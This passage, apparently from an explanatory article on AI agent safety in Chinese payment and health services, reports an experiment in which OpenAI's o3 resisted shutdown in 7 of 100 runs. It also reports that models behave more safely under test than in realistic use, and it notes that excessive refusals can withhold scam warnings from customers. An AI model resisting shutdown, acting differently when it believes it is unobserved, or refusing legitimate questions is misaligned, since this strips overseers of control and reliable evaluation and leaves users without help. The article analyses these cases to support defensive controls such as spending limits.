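Some of these controls are more dependable than others. Ordinary software can enforce a spending limit exactly, regardless of what the model outputs. Judging whether a purchase matches a customer's intention requires interpretation, probably by another model, which will miss some mismatches and raise some false alarms, as any guardrail does.

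Ant reported that APASS had connected more than a million agents from 442 providers at launch, of which 110,000, or about 11 per cent, were active. More than 50 institutions were helping to develop it, according to 财经网's *蚂蚁集团发布APASS，为智能体交易提供身份与风控服务* (2026). The number of active agents is the better measure of use. The figures don't measure how many bad payments APASS stopped or how many good ones it blocked. Chen said that commerce by agents was at an early stage and that no single company could build its security alone.

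### Where compliance falls short of safety

A model can break even a clear rule. The academy's report cites a Palisade Research experiment on o3, an OpenAI model from 2025. The researchers explicitly told o3 to allow itself to be shut down, but it resisted in 7 of 100 runs.

The test banks in GB/T 45654 could miss such a failure because they test a model's written answers, not how it uses its tools. The experiment was artificial, so it does not show how often a customer would see such behaviour. But a payment service could hardly accept an agent that ignored even a few in every hundred orders to stop.

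A model may also deceive its testers, which the academy describes as compliance on the surface and violation in substance. Its report cites research in which models with strong reasoning behaved more safely in tests than in realistic settings. The report's remedies include tests that confuse a model about whether it is in training, evaluation or use, and "honeypots", which disguise a test as a routine task. Both are meant to reveal how a model behaves when it does not expect to be checked.

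Building security in alongside capability also assumes that safeguards can keep up, which the academy gives reasons to doubt. Large models acquire abilities that their developers can neither predict nor precisely limit through training, so tests written for one version may miss what the next can do. The academy adds that models often become less factually accurate as they improve at mathematics and coding, and in its own tests language models hallucinated in more than 10 per cent of their outputs. Attack has also become easier than defence, because anyone can try to manipulate a model in ordinary language, while defenders have to protect the data, the model and the development process separately. A model may also seem safe only because it cannot yet do much harm, and that safety disappears as the model improves.

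### What permissions can limit, and the cost

Even an agent whose training has failed badly can do damage only if it has the permission and the means. If a payment agent has a limit of 1,000 yuan a day and the model does not control that limit, the agent cannot take 10,000 yuan from a customer in one day. Audit records then help the company find the fault, compensate the customer and withdraw the agent's authority.

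But a spending limit for each customer does not cap total losses. If one flaw affected all 110,000 active agents on the same day, and each had a limit of 1,000 yuan, losses could reach 110 million yuan. The operator would also need a way to stop many agents at once. Spending limits also don't prevent a chatbot from telling a customer that a fund is safe. The customer may then buy it personally, with full authority.

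Stricter controls also turn away legitimate users. A model could refuse 50,000 of a million acceptable questions and still meet the refusal limit in TC260-003. The number should be lower in everyday use, because the test concentrates on sensitive subjects. But a customer who asks whether a promised 8 per cent return is a scam could miss a timely warning if the model refuses to answer.

Human checks take time as well. Zhao reports that A Fu's users can ask a doctor to approve, correct or add to an answer. If doctors spent one minute on each of nearly 20 million consultations a day, Ant would need roughly 42,000 of them working eight-hour shifts. Review on request is feasible, but a patient convinced by a wrong answer has no reason to request it. Zhou expects that doctors could eventually supervise AI in clearly defined, low-risk tasks and intervene at any time.

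Payments involve a similar choice. The academy notes that OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent requires confirmation before important actions and pauses on a banking page if the user leaves. That protection would defeat the purpose of an agent that pays while its owner is away. An operator could require confirmation only above 200 yuan, but an attacker could then divide a theft into payments of 199 yuan. The agent therefore also needs a limit on its total spending, so a customer making a large, legitimate purchase will have to come back and approve it.
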